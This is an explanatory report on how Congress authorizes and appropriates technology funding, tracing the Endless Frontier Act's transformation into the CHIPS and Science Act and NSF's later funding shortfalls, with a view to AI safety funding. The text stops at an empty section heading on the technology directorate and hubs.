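# How Congress Reshapes Large Technology Funding Proposals, and What the Record Implies for AI Safety Funding

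## How does a federal technology proposal become money?

Congress decides how much the United States government may spend on science and technology. Two agencies recur in the history of federal civilian technology programs: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. Members of Congress sometimes propose spending far more than these agencies' ordinary budgets. The Endless Frontier Act of 2020, which proposed a new technology directorate at NSF, is one example. More recent proposals concern AI safety, meaning research and testing that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Congress rarely passes such proposals in their original form.

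A federal technology program needs two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues the program and usually states how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money, ordinarily for one fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. Different committees write the two laws, often years apart, so a program can do well in one and badly in the other.

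Suppose a senator wants a Battery Testing Office at NIST to test commercial batteries for fire risk. Her bill would give the office $20 million a year for five years but set no end date for the office itself. The office could require manufacturers to provide samples and could publish its results without the commerce secretary's approval.

### From bill to authorization

Once the senator introduces the bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles the subject, in this case Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In the House, the Science, Space, and Technology Committee handles NIST bills. Many bills stop in committee, because committees don't have to act on them. If the chair takes up the bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

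At a markup or later, members can offer a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text of a bill. The 2025 Congressional Record contains one for the FY2026 spending bills, which opens with the standard phrase "Strike all after the enacting clause" and merges five bills into one. A bill can therefore keep its number and sponsor even if all its text is replaced. In the battery case, a substitute at markup changes the power to demand samples into a power to request them.

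The full chamber then debates the bill and may amend it again. In the House, the Rules Committee usually decides which amendments members may offer. No Senate committee has that power, and ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 of 100 votes, according to *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022), a report from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

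Finally, the House and Senate must pass identical text. Either a conference committee with members from both chambers writes a compromise, or the chambers send amendments back and forth until one accepts the other's version. Say the House wanted $60 million for the battery office and the Senate wanted $100 million. They settle on $80 million over five years. They also add an expiry date at the end of the fifth year, give the office a second task (helping American battery makers compete) and let the secretary veto what it publishes. When the president signs the bill, the Battery Testing Office exists in law but still has no money.

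### Permission without money

*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) describes an authorized amount, such as the $80 million, as a procedural ceiling. Under House and Senate rules, a member can object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount, and the objection can remove the excess from the bill. But the House can waive its rule, and an appropriation above the ceiling still has full legal force if it is enacted.

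Congress may provide less than it authorized, or nothing, even where the authorizing law specifies "not less than" a certain amount. The House treats such wording as just another authorization. Congress can also fund a program whose authorization has expired, or which never had one, since the appropriation then serves as its own authorization.

Stating explicit sums in authorizing laws is a fairly modern practice. In the nineteenth century, these laws mostly set up programs permanently and left the amounts to annual appropriations acts. The phrase "authorized to be appropriated" came into use in the 1920s, and in 1937 alone Congress passed more than 100 measures with definite amounts. Saturno writes that, at a minimum, those amounts served as recommendations from the policy committees to the appropriations committees.

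An authorization's other provisions carry more legal weight than its dollar amount. They set out what the agency may do, and an agency may perform only functions for which it has some statutory authority. The agency's duties also remain in force if Congress does not appropriate the money. NIST could be legally required to test batteries but have no funds to do so and no right to use money that Congress provided for something else.

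Some programs skip the second step because the authorizing law itself provides the money, with no yearly vote. This is mandatory, or direct, spending, and it makes up well over half of the federal total, including most major entitlement programs, according to *Authorizations and Appropriations*, an archived Energy Department page. Research agencies depend mainly on discretionary spending, which Congress sets in appropriations acts. Congress can also provide discretionary money years ahead. The infrastructure law of 2021 and a later public safety law supplied $1.391 billion in such advance money for FY2026 to the agencies in the bill that funds NSF and NIST, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). A sponsor who secures mandatory or advance funding avoids most of the process described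 next, which the battery office has to go through every year.

### The yearly round

The budget process begins inside the executive branch. NIST sends its budget request to the Commerce Department, which sends a request to the White House budget office. The president then submits a budget to Congress, by law on the first Monday in February, though often later. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows how long this takes. In June 2026, NIST was waiting for approval of its FY2026 spending plan and following the House and Senate markups for FY2027, while work had already begun on the FY2028 request. An office that Congress authorizes in midsummer may well miss the next request.

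The president's request starts the discussion but is not binding. For FY2027, the administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, less than half of the $1,847.1 million Congress enacted for FY2026, and proposed cutting NSF's funding by 54.7%. The House markup included $1,299.8 million for NIST.

Congress sets a total for discretionary spending, usually in a budget resolution, and each chamber's Appropriations Committee divides that total among twelve subcommittees. Each subcommittee's share is its ceiling, called a "302(b) suballocation" after a section of the Congressional Budget Act. NIST and NSF share a subcommittee with the Justice Department and NASA. That subcommittee writes the yearly Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which provided $82.6 billion in FY2026: $37.1 billion for Justice, $33.2 billion for the science agencies, $11.1 billion for Commerce and $1.2 billion for a few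 smaller bodies. The battery office therefore competes with the FBI, federal prisons and weather satellites, but not directly with medical research or the army, which are funded under other ceilings. Once the subcommittee has reached its ceiling, any extra money for the office has to come out of something else in the bill.

Within the ceiling, the subcommittee's chair presents a draft, the "chair's mark", and the text goes through markups in the subcommittee and the full committee. After that come the floor and a House–Senate negotiation, much as for an authorization. Other members can send in requests too. Some ask for a sum for a program, some for particular wording. A third sort directs money to a named local project, which is what people usually mean by an earmark. (The House calls it community project funding, the Senate congressionally directed spending, and government lawyers use "earmark"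 more broadly for any portion of an appropriation that Congress sets aside for a purpose.)

Earmarks can make an agency look much richer than it is. NIST's total funding rose 60% between FY2025 and FY2026, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million. Without earmarks, it rose about 2%, to $1,183.9 million, according to Gates and Szakal's figures. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs, which would include a testing office, fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

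### "Up to" and "no less than"

An appropriations act provides money in large lump sums. The account that covers NIST's laboratories held $1,249.2 million in FY2026, and an office with a budget of around $10 million may not appear in the act at all. Congress sets its share in report language, the directions in the statement that accompanies the act. House and Senate negotiators write this final statement, but earlier committee reports can still apply. In the statement for another FY2026 bill, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), the negotiators gave the House committee's report the same weight as their own statement wherever they had not contradicted it. Anyone looking for a small program's budget may therefore have to read two or three documents.

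The wording matters as much as the amount because it determines whether that amount is a minimum or a maximum. For FY2026, Federal Budget IQ quotes a direction of "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million for the federal office that evaluates AI models, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The "up to" wording limits the office's funding without guaranteeing it a minimum.

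GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the standard manual from Congress's audit agency, explains the legal effect of such phrases. If a statute sets a floor, the agency may not move any unspent part of the sum to other purposes. If it sets a ceiling, the agency may move the money and need not spend anything on the item. For example, Congress allowed the State Department "not more than" $34 million for the United Nations Population Fund, and GAO concluded in 2002 that the law did not require the department to give the fund any money.

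Floors and ceilings are weaker still when they appear in report language. *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021) explains that the statement accompanying an appropriations act is not law on its own, because the two chambers do not vote on it and the president does not sign it. In 2013, Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and the accompanying statement directed the bureau to report its findings. When private plaintiffs sued over what the report had left out, a court held that the act did not require the bureau to submit one.

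Report language becomes binding if Congress incorporates it in the act by reference. Section 4 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 119–74* (2026), which contains the FY2026 CJS act, gives the explanatory statement the same effect as one from a conference committee. That provision by itself probably adds little legal force, because a federal appeals court has held that a conference committee's statement also lacks the force of law.

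Without a binding direction, an agency can usually decline to fund a program from a lump-sum appropriation, as long as the program is not mandatory and the money goes to another authorized purpose. This is a risk for sponsors of new programs. In a 1978 case described in GAO's manual, the Agriculture Department wanted to spend an appropriation on projects already under way, although the committee reports had meant it for new ones. GAO found this lawful because the instruction appeared only in the reports.

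Stiff notes, however, that agencies do not ordinarily disregard the appropriators' views. The same committees write next year's bill, which helps explain why. Whether the committees set a floor or a ceiling therefore matters in practice. NIST would be defying them if it spent $40 million on AI research against a floor of $55 million, but not if it spent $3 million on the evaluation office against a ceiling of $10 million.

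The last step is the agency's spending plan, which turns the act and the statement into budgets for individual offices. This can take months. President Trump signed the FY2026 act on 23 January 2026, and NIST's plan was still under executive branch review in mid-June, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left. The executive branch may not refuse to use appropriated money except in limited circumstances, and Congress restricts how far an agency can shift funds between and within accounts. But these rules protect the appropriation as a whole much better than they protect a small office inside it.

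### When the bills are late

Congress almost never finishes its appropriations by October 1, when the fiscal year starts, so the process above rarely runs on schedule. When Congress misses that date, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), Congress needed at least one in 46 of the 49 fiscal years from FY1977 to FY2025. The last year without one was FY1997, and since then continuing resolutions have been in effect for an average of 118 days a year.

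A continuing resolution is a nuisance for an established program, but it can keep a new one from starting. It normally funds each activity at the previous year's rate, in proportion to the number of days it covers. The battery office had no funding last year, so its rate is zero. The resolution also typically bars agencies from starting any activity that had no funding the year before, so NIST can't launch the office with other money from the same resolution. The office can still start if Congress writes an exception for it (an "anomaly") into the resolution, and NIST can sometimes use money left over from earlier years instead.

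Sometimes Congress never passes the regular bills and instead funds agencies through a continuing resolution until the end of the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* lists four such resolutions since 2000, and the one for FY2025 covered all twelve bills. FY2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, followed by a stopgap to 30 January, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The CJS act became law a week before that deadline. At the end of November 2026, all twelve FY2027 bills were unfinished and the current stopgap was due to expire on 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, an Appropriations Committee member, as expecting another stopgap to last until February or March.

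### What it means to survive intact

A proposal may change in several ways at once during this process, so "Congress funded it" or "Congress gutted it" is too crude a description. A proposal survives intact if it keeps its money, mission, home agency, powers and independence, and duration.

The money test rests on a ratio, the share retained:

share retained = amount enacted ÷ amount first proposed

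Both amounts have to cover the same purpose and the same number of years. Had Congress added $300 million for battery factories to the bill, the total would have grown almost fourfold, but the share retained for testing would still be 80%. Authorizations and appropriations each have their own share. The battery office kept 80% in its authorization. Suppose it then received nothing in its first year, under a full-year continuing resolution, "up to" $10 million in each of the next two years, and $15 million in each of the last two. Its appropriations would total at most $50 million, a share of at most 50%. Strictly speaking, any share under 100% is a failure, but reporting the share is more useful because it distinguishes a proposal that kept 95% from one that kept 5%.

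| Test | As proposed | As it turned out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 million over five years | $80 million authorized, at most $50 million appropriated | 80%, then at most 50% |
| Mission | Test batteries for fire risk | Test batteries and help American makers compete | Diluted |
| Home agency | NIST | NIST | Pass |
| Powers and independence | Demand samples, publish freely | Ask for samples, publish if the secretary agrees | Fail |
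| Duration | No end date | Expires after five years | Fail |

An office can pass one test and fail another. If Congress had provided all $100 million and changed nothing else in the second-to-last column, the office would pass the money test, but a manufacturer could still decline to send in a dangerous battery. An office could also have every power its sponsor wanted but no budget to hire a chemist. Of the five tests, mission requires the most judgment, because a second task may be harmless or may occupy most of the staff, and the wording of the law won't always settle which. A name change is not a test, because Congress or a secretary can change an office's name or its work without changing the other.

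## What happened to the Endless Frontier Act between 2020 and 2022?

The Endless Frontier Act began as a plan to give NSF a technology directorate with $100 billion to spend over five years. In August 2022, Congress authorized $16.3 billion for that directorate in the CHIPS and Science Act, or $20.3 billion counting some fellowships in another NSF account. The same act appropriated, rather than only authorized, about $53 billion for semiconductors, although the original bill had no semiconductor subsidy program.

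### Origins

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who then led the Senate minority, first described the idea publicly on 5 November 2019, at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body chartered by Congress. *Schumer Floats Proposal for Major New Research-Funding Entity* (Thomas, 2019) reports that he wanted a "National Science and Technology Foundation" to spend $100 billion over five years on AI, quantum computing, robotics and 5G networks. NSF's entire budget at the time was $8.1 billion a year. Schumer argued that companies no longer paid for the kind of basic research Bell Laboratories had once done, and that China and Russia were committing to AI more seriously than the United States. The new body would be a "subsidiary" of NSF with its own board. Schumer did not indicate whether it would outlast the five years.

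The idea seems to have had more than one source. Schumer and his Republican partner, Todd Young of Indiana, have said they came up with it while talking in the Senate gym. Schumer also had input from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the commission. In early 2021, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) recommended a similar plan, a National Technology Foundation whose funding would reach $20 billion a year by FY2026, with AI first on a list of eight priority technologies. But the commission wanted an independent agency alongside NSF, whereas Schumer and Young put theirs inside NSF. Mitch Ambrose, who covered the bill for the American Institute of Physics, wrote in *Halftime for R&D Push as Senate Passes Endless Frontier Bill* (Ambrose, 2021) that it "remains opaque" how the sponsors settled on NSF.

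### The 2020 bill

Schumer and Young introduced the Endless Frontier Act in late May 2020, with Representatives Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican, as House sponsors. NSF would become the National Science and Technology Foundation. Its new directorate would start with $2 billion in FY2021 and reach $35 billion a year in FY2024, more than four times the whole agency's budget. Ambrose (2020), in *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology*, set out how the bill would divide the $100 billion:

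| Use | Minimum share |
|---|---|
| University technology centers | 35% |
| NSF's existing science directorates | 15% |
| Scholarships, fellowships and traineeships | 15% |
| Testbeds, including fabrication facilities | 10% |
| Moving inventions from laboratory to market | 5% |

The directorate would work on at most ten "key technology areas", which NSF's director would revisit every four years. A deputy director appointed by the president would lead the directorate. NSF normally relies on outside scientists to review proposals and shape the direction of research, but the bill let the directorate hire program managers like those at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where individual managers have wide freedom to pursue a chosen technical goal.

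Two clauses protected NSF's older work. The directorate would receive nothing in any year when the rest of the agency's budget fell after adjusting for inflation, and the director could not move money into it from other parts of NSF. The $100 billion was therefore meant to add to NSF's existing budget. A separate $10 billion would pay for 10 to 15 "regional technology hubs" under the Commerce Department, in places that were not yet leading centers of innovation.

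Former heads of NSF disagreed about the plan. Arden Bement, director from 2004 to 2010, thought the directorate would be a "mistake" and that applied research belonged with agencies with a practical mission. France Córdova, who had left the post two months earlier, argued that it would not dilute NSF's purpose because basic and applied research had grown together. She also thought creating a separate agency would take too long.

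The Senate Commerce Committee did not hold a hearing on the legislation until April 2021. By then the 2020 bill had expired with the previous Congress, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it.

### Resistance in April 2021

The bill's prospects looked better in 2021 because Schumer, now majority leader, could bring it to the floor, and the Biden administration supported the idea of the directorate. But the senators whose committees handled science policy wanted changes, and *Senators Pump Brakes on Endless Frontier Act* (Ambrose, 2021) reported that the sponsors had delayed reintroducing it.

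Some objections were about geography. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, complained that nearly half of federal research dollars over 20 years had gone to six states. He wasn't interested in advancing a bill that didn't change this. John Thune of South Dakota agreed, and asked how the bill could make better use of the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories. Joe Manchin and Ben Ray Luján, both Democrats, wanted a larger role for that department too. John Barrasso, the top Republican on the energy committee, warned of a "wasteful rivalry" between the department and the National Science Foundation.

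Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's Democratic chair, was more concerned about whether NSF would ever receive the money. Its budget still hadn't reached the levels Congress had recommended in laws passed in 2007 and 2010, which were modest compared with the bill's. Kelvin Droegemeier, President Trump's former science adviser, testified that NSF was badly underfunded but that he couldn't see how the bill's many centers, testbeds and hubs would fit together. He wanted the whole agency to use the DARPA model.

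Fourteen senators introduced the new version on 20 April as S. 1260. It dropped the plan to rename NSF; the official title of the House companion, the U.S. Congress's *Endless Frontier Act*, refers to a directorate "in the National Science Foundation".

### The markup of 12 May 2021

The Commerce Committee took up the bill three weeks later and made its deepest cuts in a single meeting. Cantwell and Wicker opened with a substitute amendment that cut the directorate's funding from $100 billion to about $45 billion. Unlike the original bill, the substitute also set spending targets for the rest of NSF, raising that part of the budget from $8.5 billion to $11.1 billion a year by the end of the period. The committee accepted the substitute without objection.

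Luján then proposed an amendment to take another $16 billion from the directorate and authorize $17 billion for the Energy Department to work on the same technologies. *Senate Taking Endless Frontier Act Dispute Into Floor Debate* (Ambrose 2021) describes the resulting fight. The day before, Luján and 19 other senators had written to Schumer that the bill could "undermine" the national laboratories by giving NSF work that duplicated theirs. Fifteen of the 20 represented states with a national laboratory. Young accused the amendment's supporters of "parochial" motives and objected that the amendment didn't specify what the money was for. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee replied that the country's fastest computer was at the Oak Ridge laboratory in her state. The amendment passed 23 to 5.

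COSSA's *Senate Passes Sweeping U.S. Competitiveness Legislation, Includes Endless Frontier Act* attributed the directorate's losses to amendments that spread the money among other agencies. This explains only part of the cut. The directorate lost about $71 billion of its original $100 billion that day, and the substitute removed roughly $55 billion of that before Luján spoke. Little of the $55 billion reappeared elsewhere in NSF. The committee authorized $52.0 billion over five years for the agency's existing work, less than $10 billion above the $42.4 billion needed to keep its budget flat.

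Meanwhile, the bill grew. Members approved over 100 amendments and folded in 21 separate bills, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *The Endless Frontier Act* (2021). Some additions were related to the bill's subject, such as scholarships for AI students who agree to work for the government. Others covered rural science teaching, sexual harassment in research, country-of-origin labels for goods sold online, and a ban on selling shark fins. Cantwell added a NASA bill that recommended $10 billion for two lunar landing systems. NASA had just chosen a single lander, and Blue Origin, which is based in her state, had led one of the losing teams.

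The committee put the total at roughly $120 billion over five years, more than the 2020 bill's $110 billion, which included the hubs, so the proposal appeared to be growing if judged by the total alone.

The committee approved the bill 24 to 4, with only Republicans opposed. Young voted yes, although he had called the Energy Department provisions a "poison pill" and promised to restore the directorate's money on the floor. Wicker also voted yes but called the bill "not ready for prime time". Jerry Moran of Kansas, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that funds NSF, warned that it would be hard to appropriate anything close to the authorized amounts.

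### The Senate package and the House alternatives

A week after the markup, Schumer announced that he would combine the Endless Frontier Act with other committees' bills on trade, foreign policy and research security. The combined bill, the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), was 2,376 pages long. Senators filed more than 600 further amendments and adopted a handful. One recommended doubling DARPA's $3.5 billion annual budget so that a third agency could work on the same technologies.

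Young did not restore the directorate's money. He told Bloomberg that he had come to see "some upsides" to research in the national laboratories, including their experience protecting intellectual property. The Senate passed the package on 8 June 2021 by 68 to 32. It still included $29 billion for the directorate, with the annual amount rising from $1.8 billion in FY2022 to $9.3 billion in FY2026.

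The sponsors had also given up some of the directorate's independence by dropping the plan for the president to appoint its leaders. FABBS, which represents scientific societies in psychology and brain research, welcomed that change. The Senate also removed a provision that would have let the White House science office control new NSF funds.

The House never voted on the Senate's package. Its Science Committee had written its own bill, the NSF for the Future Act, with support from many scientific societies that had not endorsed Schumer and Young's. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's Democratic chair, said the Senate approach came close to "imposing a new, ill-fitting mission on NSF". Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, considered the Senate's plan unsustainable. The committee approved its alternative by voice vote on 15 June. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges,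 the committee's bill authorized $78 billion for NSF, nearly as much as the Senate's $81 billion, but included only $13.2 billion for a new directorate.

The House directorate, named "Science and Engineering Solutions", also had a different purpose. It would start from problems such as climate change and cybersecurity, including some that technology alone couldn't solve. The Senate version started from a list of technologies and the need to stay ahead of China. ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, urged negotiators to choose the Senate's design in *The Senate Proposal for a New NSF Directorate Is Superior* (2022).

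The House passed the NSF bill and a companion bill for the Energy Department in June 2021. In February 2022, it put both into its own larger package, the America COMPETES Act. The House package authorized $7 billion for regional hubs and the Senate's authorized $10 billion, according to *America COMPETES Act (H.R. 4521) and U.S. Innovation and Competition Act* (2022), a comparison by AAU, an association of research universities. Both packages included $52 billion for semiconductors.

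### How the semiconductor money got in

Congress had created the semiconductor programs before it took up S. 1260. The CHIPS for America Act, which became law at the start of 2021 as part of the annual defense act, authorized federal support for chip factories and research but provided no money. Supporters needed an appropriation, and the Endless Frontier Act was a popular bill headed to the Senate floor. Schumer put $52 billion for the chip programs and $1.5 billion for wireless networks into the package he announced in May 2021.

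The chip money was appropriated directly, so unlike NSF's, it would not depend on the yearly spending bills. Bernie Sanders, the only non-Republican senator to vote against the package, called the semiconductor subsidies "corporate welfare".

House and Senate negotiators began formal talks in May 2022, but the talks stalled in early July. *Congressional Update* (2022), by the university lobbying firm Lewis-Burke Associates, attributes the stall to disagreements over trade and other contentious provisions. By then, chip companies were warning that they might build in countries that already had subsidy programs, and the Senate considered passing the chip subsidies alone. *CHIPS and Science Act heads to Biden's desk* (Ambrose and Thomas, 2022) recounts that a group of senators persuaded their colleagues to attach the science provisions, which the negotiators had already settled.

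In 2022 the science provisions were an addition to a chip bill, the reverse of the arrangement in 2021. S. 1260 never became law. On 19 July 2022, senators offered the new text as a substitute amendment to H.R. 4346, an unrelated House bill from the previous summer. The Senate passed it 64 to 33 on 27 July, the House followed 243 to 187 the next day, and President Biden signed it on 9 August.

Only the semiconductor programs came with money, partly because Congress had already authorized them. They still needed an appropriation, but the two chambers had agreed on the amount. The companies could also set a deadline by threatening to build elsewhere, and NSF had no comparable threat to make. Science organizations did try to get money into the final act. They knew that appropriations had fallen short after the laws of 2007 and 2010, so they asked for a guaranteed "down payment" of $10 billion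 for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department, but Congress refused.

The act appropriated $39 billion for factories and equipment, $11 billion for Commerce Department research programs, $2 billion for the Defense Department and $500 million for international work through the State Department. It also gave NSF $200 million to train semiconductor workers, which was the only money the agency received from a law that had started as a plan to transform it. Congress added a 25% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing, which had not been in either chamber's earlier package and was worth an estimated $22 billion over five years.

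### The versions compared

The sums below cover five years unless marked otherwise. The only appropriations among them are the semiconductor funds in the Senate and House packages and the final act.

| Date | Version | Technology directorate | NSF as a whole | Other agencies | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Endless Frontier Act | $100bn | No total set | Commerce hubs $10bn | None |
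| 12 May 2021 | Committee substitute, before the Luján amendment | About $45bn | Existing work rising to $11.1bn a year | No new Energy Department sum | Not yet funded |
| 12 May 2021 | Endless Frontier Act as approved in committee | $29bn | $81bn | Energy $16.9bn; hubs $8bn; space just over $10bn | $2bn for older types of chip, authorized only |
| 8 June 2021 | U.S. Innovation and Competition Act (Senate) | $29bn | $81bn | Energy $17bn; hubs $10bn; DARPA's budget doubled | $52bn |
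| June 2021 | NSF for the Future Act (House) | $13.2bn | $78bn | Energy about $50bn, in a companion bill | None |
| February 2022 | America COMPETES Act (House) | $13.2bn | $78bn | Energy science rising to $11bn a year; hubs $7bn | $52bn |
| August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | $16.3bn, or $20.3bn with fellowships | $81bn | Energy about $65bn; hubs $10bn; NIST $10bn | $52.7bn, plus a tax credit |

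The last row gives two figures for the directorate, and politicians and lobbyists used both. The enacted text, the U.S. Congress's *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act, Title III* (2022), authorizes $1.5 billion for the directorate in FY2023, rising to $4.1 billion in FY2027, for a total of $16.3 billion. It also authorizes $4.0 billion in a separate part of NSF's budget, for science education, to fund fellowships, traineeships and scholarships connected with the directorate's work. Supporters added the two amounts together. For example, *CHIPS and Science Bill*, from Senator Cantwell's office, lists "Tech Directorate: $20 billion".

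### How much of the money was new?

The totals in the table are not all comparable. The $100 billion of 2020 was meant to come on top of NSF's existing budget, whereas the $81 billion of 2022 includes it. Even if Congress had done nothing except keep NSF's funding level, most of that $81 billion would have been spent anyway. The University of California's *CHIPS and Science Act Summary* (2022) separates the two:

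| Agency | Five-year authorization | Increase over existing budgets |
|---|---|---|
| NSF technology directorate, including fellowships | $20bn | $20bn |
| Rest of NSF | $61bn | $16bn |
| Energy Department | $65bn | $6.5bn |
| Commerce Department regional programs | $11bn | $11bn |
| NIST | $10bn | $5bn |
| Total | $167bn | $58.5bn |

On this count, only about a third of the total was new. Other summaries give a different total, $102 billion, which matches the same table's total without the Energy Department.

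The Energy Department's supporters also got less than they appeared to have won. In May 2021, the committee had described the department's $16.9 billion as "supplemental", meaning on top of its other funds. By 2022, the department's total authorization was $65 billion, but only $6.5 billion of that was an increase over its existing budget.

The amount of new money for NSF as a whole barely changed after the May 2021 markup. The Senate package would have added $38.6 billion over five years and the House bill $35.6 billion, compared with holding NSF at its FY2021 budget. The final act added about $36 billion, according to the University of California, which used a slightly later baseline. So the chambers' long dispute was mainly over how to divide an increase they had more or less agreed on. The House wanted more of it for NSF's existing programs, and the final act set the directorate's own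 budget line at $16.3 billion, much closer to the House's $13.2 billion than to the Senate's $29 billion.

### AI in the bill

AI remained a priority technology throughout. It was the first technology Schumer named in 2019, and "artificial intelligence and machine learning" came first in the 2020 bill's list of ten key areas. The final act adopted the Senate's list, which also included AI, although NSF must review the list periodically and could in principle remove AI from it.

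But being on the list did not give a technology its own budget. The 2020 bill reserved shares of the directorate's money for activities such as fellowships and testbeds, but none for a particular technology. The final act authorizes sums for most of the directorate's activities and also leaves open the split between AI and the nine other areas. The directorate's funding shrank from $100 billion to about $20 billion, so AI research would have received less even with the same share. An even split, which nobody proposed, would have given each of the ten areas about $2 billion instead of $10 billion.

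The commission on AI had asked for much more, with civilian federal spending on AI research doubling every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026. Its priorities included ways to test AI systems and assess their risks. Young cited the $32 billion during the markup to argue that $100 billion for ten technologies was modest. Congress did not adopt the commission's target in the act, but it kept the AI scholarships from the 2021 markup and ordered a study of the AI research capacity of American universities.

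### The five tests

The directorate kept 16% of the funding its sponsors first proposed, or 20% with fellowships included. The 20% figure is the fairer comparison because the original $100 billion also included fellowships. But the directorate kept 70% of the $29 billion that the Senate passed in 2021, which also covered fellowships.

Schumer and Young's bill also proposed $10 billion for regional hubs. The committee cut this to $8 billion and the House to $7 billion, but the final act restored the full amount. It required at least 20 hubs if there was enough money, up from the 10 to 15 planned in the 2020 bill, so each hub would probably get less.

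The mission became broader. The final act kept the Senate's ten technologies and added as many as five "societal, national, and geostrategic challenges" from the House side, among them climate change and unequal access to education. It called for both the House's "use-inspired" research and the Senate's "technology-driven" research. Lewis-Burke Associates noted that the directorate received authority for every activity in either chamber's bill, from testbeds to fellowships for entrepreneurs. The negotiators combined the two chambers' lists of tasks without combining their budgets. I would call that fairly mild dilution, because the 2020 bill had already tied its technologies to goals such as health, education and the environment.

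The directorate stayed at NSF, as proposed, but it lost exclusive responsibility for the ten technologies. The final act also authorizes $11.2 billion for the Energy Department to work on them. It drops the proposed doubling of DARPA's budget.

The proposal fared worst on the directorate's powers and independence. The final act did not restore the presidentially appointed head or require the directorate's program managers to work like DARPA's. The Computing Research Association's *“Chips and Science” NSF Legislation, Formerly the USICA and COMPETES Acts* (2022) found "little that can be described as prescriptive" in the provisions on the directorate. NSF could therefore run it much like its other directorates, which the sponsors had set out to avoid. It is harder to judge whether this made the directorate less independent. It had less freedom from NSF's usual management, but a head chosen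 by the president might have brought it closer to the White House.

Both the 2020 bill and the final act set out five years of funding, but two years of negotiation moved the start from FY2021 to FY2023.

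## How often does Congress fund what it authorizes?

The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $81 billion for NSF from FY2023 to FY2027. For the first four of those years, Congress appropriated $36.7 billion, 59% of the amount authorized for that period. Some shortfall is normal, but the gap has rarely been this wide. Authorizing laws have specified a sum for NSF in 39 fiscal years since 1969, and the regular appropriation reached that sum in only two of them, FY1986 and FY2000.

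### NSF since 2022

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated or proposed | Share | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9bn | $9.9bn | 83% | $2.0bn |
| 2024 | $15.6bn | $9.1bn | 58% | $8.6bn |
| 2025 | $16.7bn | $9.1bn | 54% | $16.3bn |
| 2026 | $17.8bn | $8.75bn | 49% | $25.3bn |
| 2027, president's request | $18.9bn | $4.0bn | 21% | $40.3bn |
| 2027, House bill | $18.9bn | $7.0bn | 37% | $37.3bn |
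| 2027, Senate bill | $18.9bn | $8.8bn | 47% | $35.5bn |

The authorized sums and the appropriations through FY2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The later figures come from COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

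FY2023 was the best of the four years because Congress added a one-time supplement of $1.04 billion. AIP's *FY23 Budget Outcomes* notes that $335 million of it was specifically for carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act. The next year, discretionary spending was under new caps, Congress added no supplement, and NSF's budget fell by 8%.

The 59% overstates Congress's follow-through because it includes the $35.4 billion that four more years at the FY2022 budget of $8.8 billion would have provided anyway. The act authorized $26.7 billion on top of that, and Congress provided $1.4 billion of it, or about 5%. After adjusting for inflation, funding did not increase.

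Congress has been just as unwilling to make the cuts the president wants. For FY2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a 57% cut. The House committee proposed $7.0 billion, the Senate committee $9.0 billion, and the final act provided $8.75 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress gave all five of the research agencies covered in the report more than the president had requested. The previous year's budget seems to predict NSF's next appropriation much better than either the authorization or the president's request does.

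The proposals for FY2027 are nearly the same as those for FY2026. If the final figure again falls at the same point between the House and Senate bills, NSF will get about $8.6 billion. NSF's supporters aren't asking for the authorized amount either. The Coalition for National Science Funding wants $9.9 billion, about half of the $18.9 billion the act authorizes (McKenzie 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*).

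There was still no final figure in early December 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported that the Senate committee had published its draft only on 12 November. The current stopgap expires on 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on 3 December toward combining another stopgap with the annual defense policy bill. Trapnell writes that the White House has reportedly suggested running the new stopgap to 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February.

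Either date would push the decision into the next Congress. Democrats won the House in November and take control on 3 January. Every Democrat on the House subcommittee voted against the $7.0 billion bill in April, so the new House may initially propose more, though the Senate and the president will still have to agree.

### The technology directorate and the hubs

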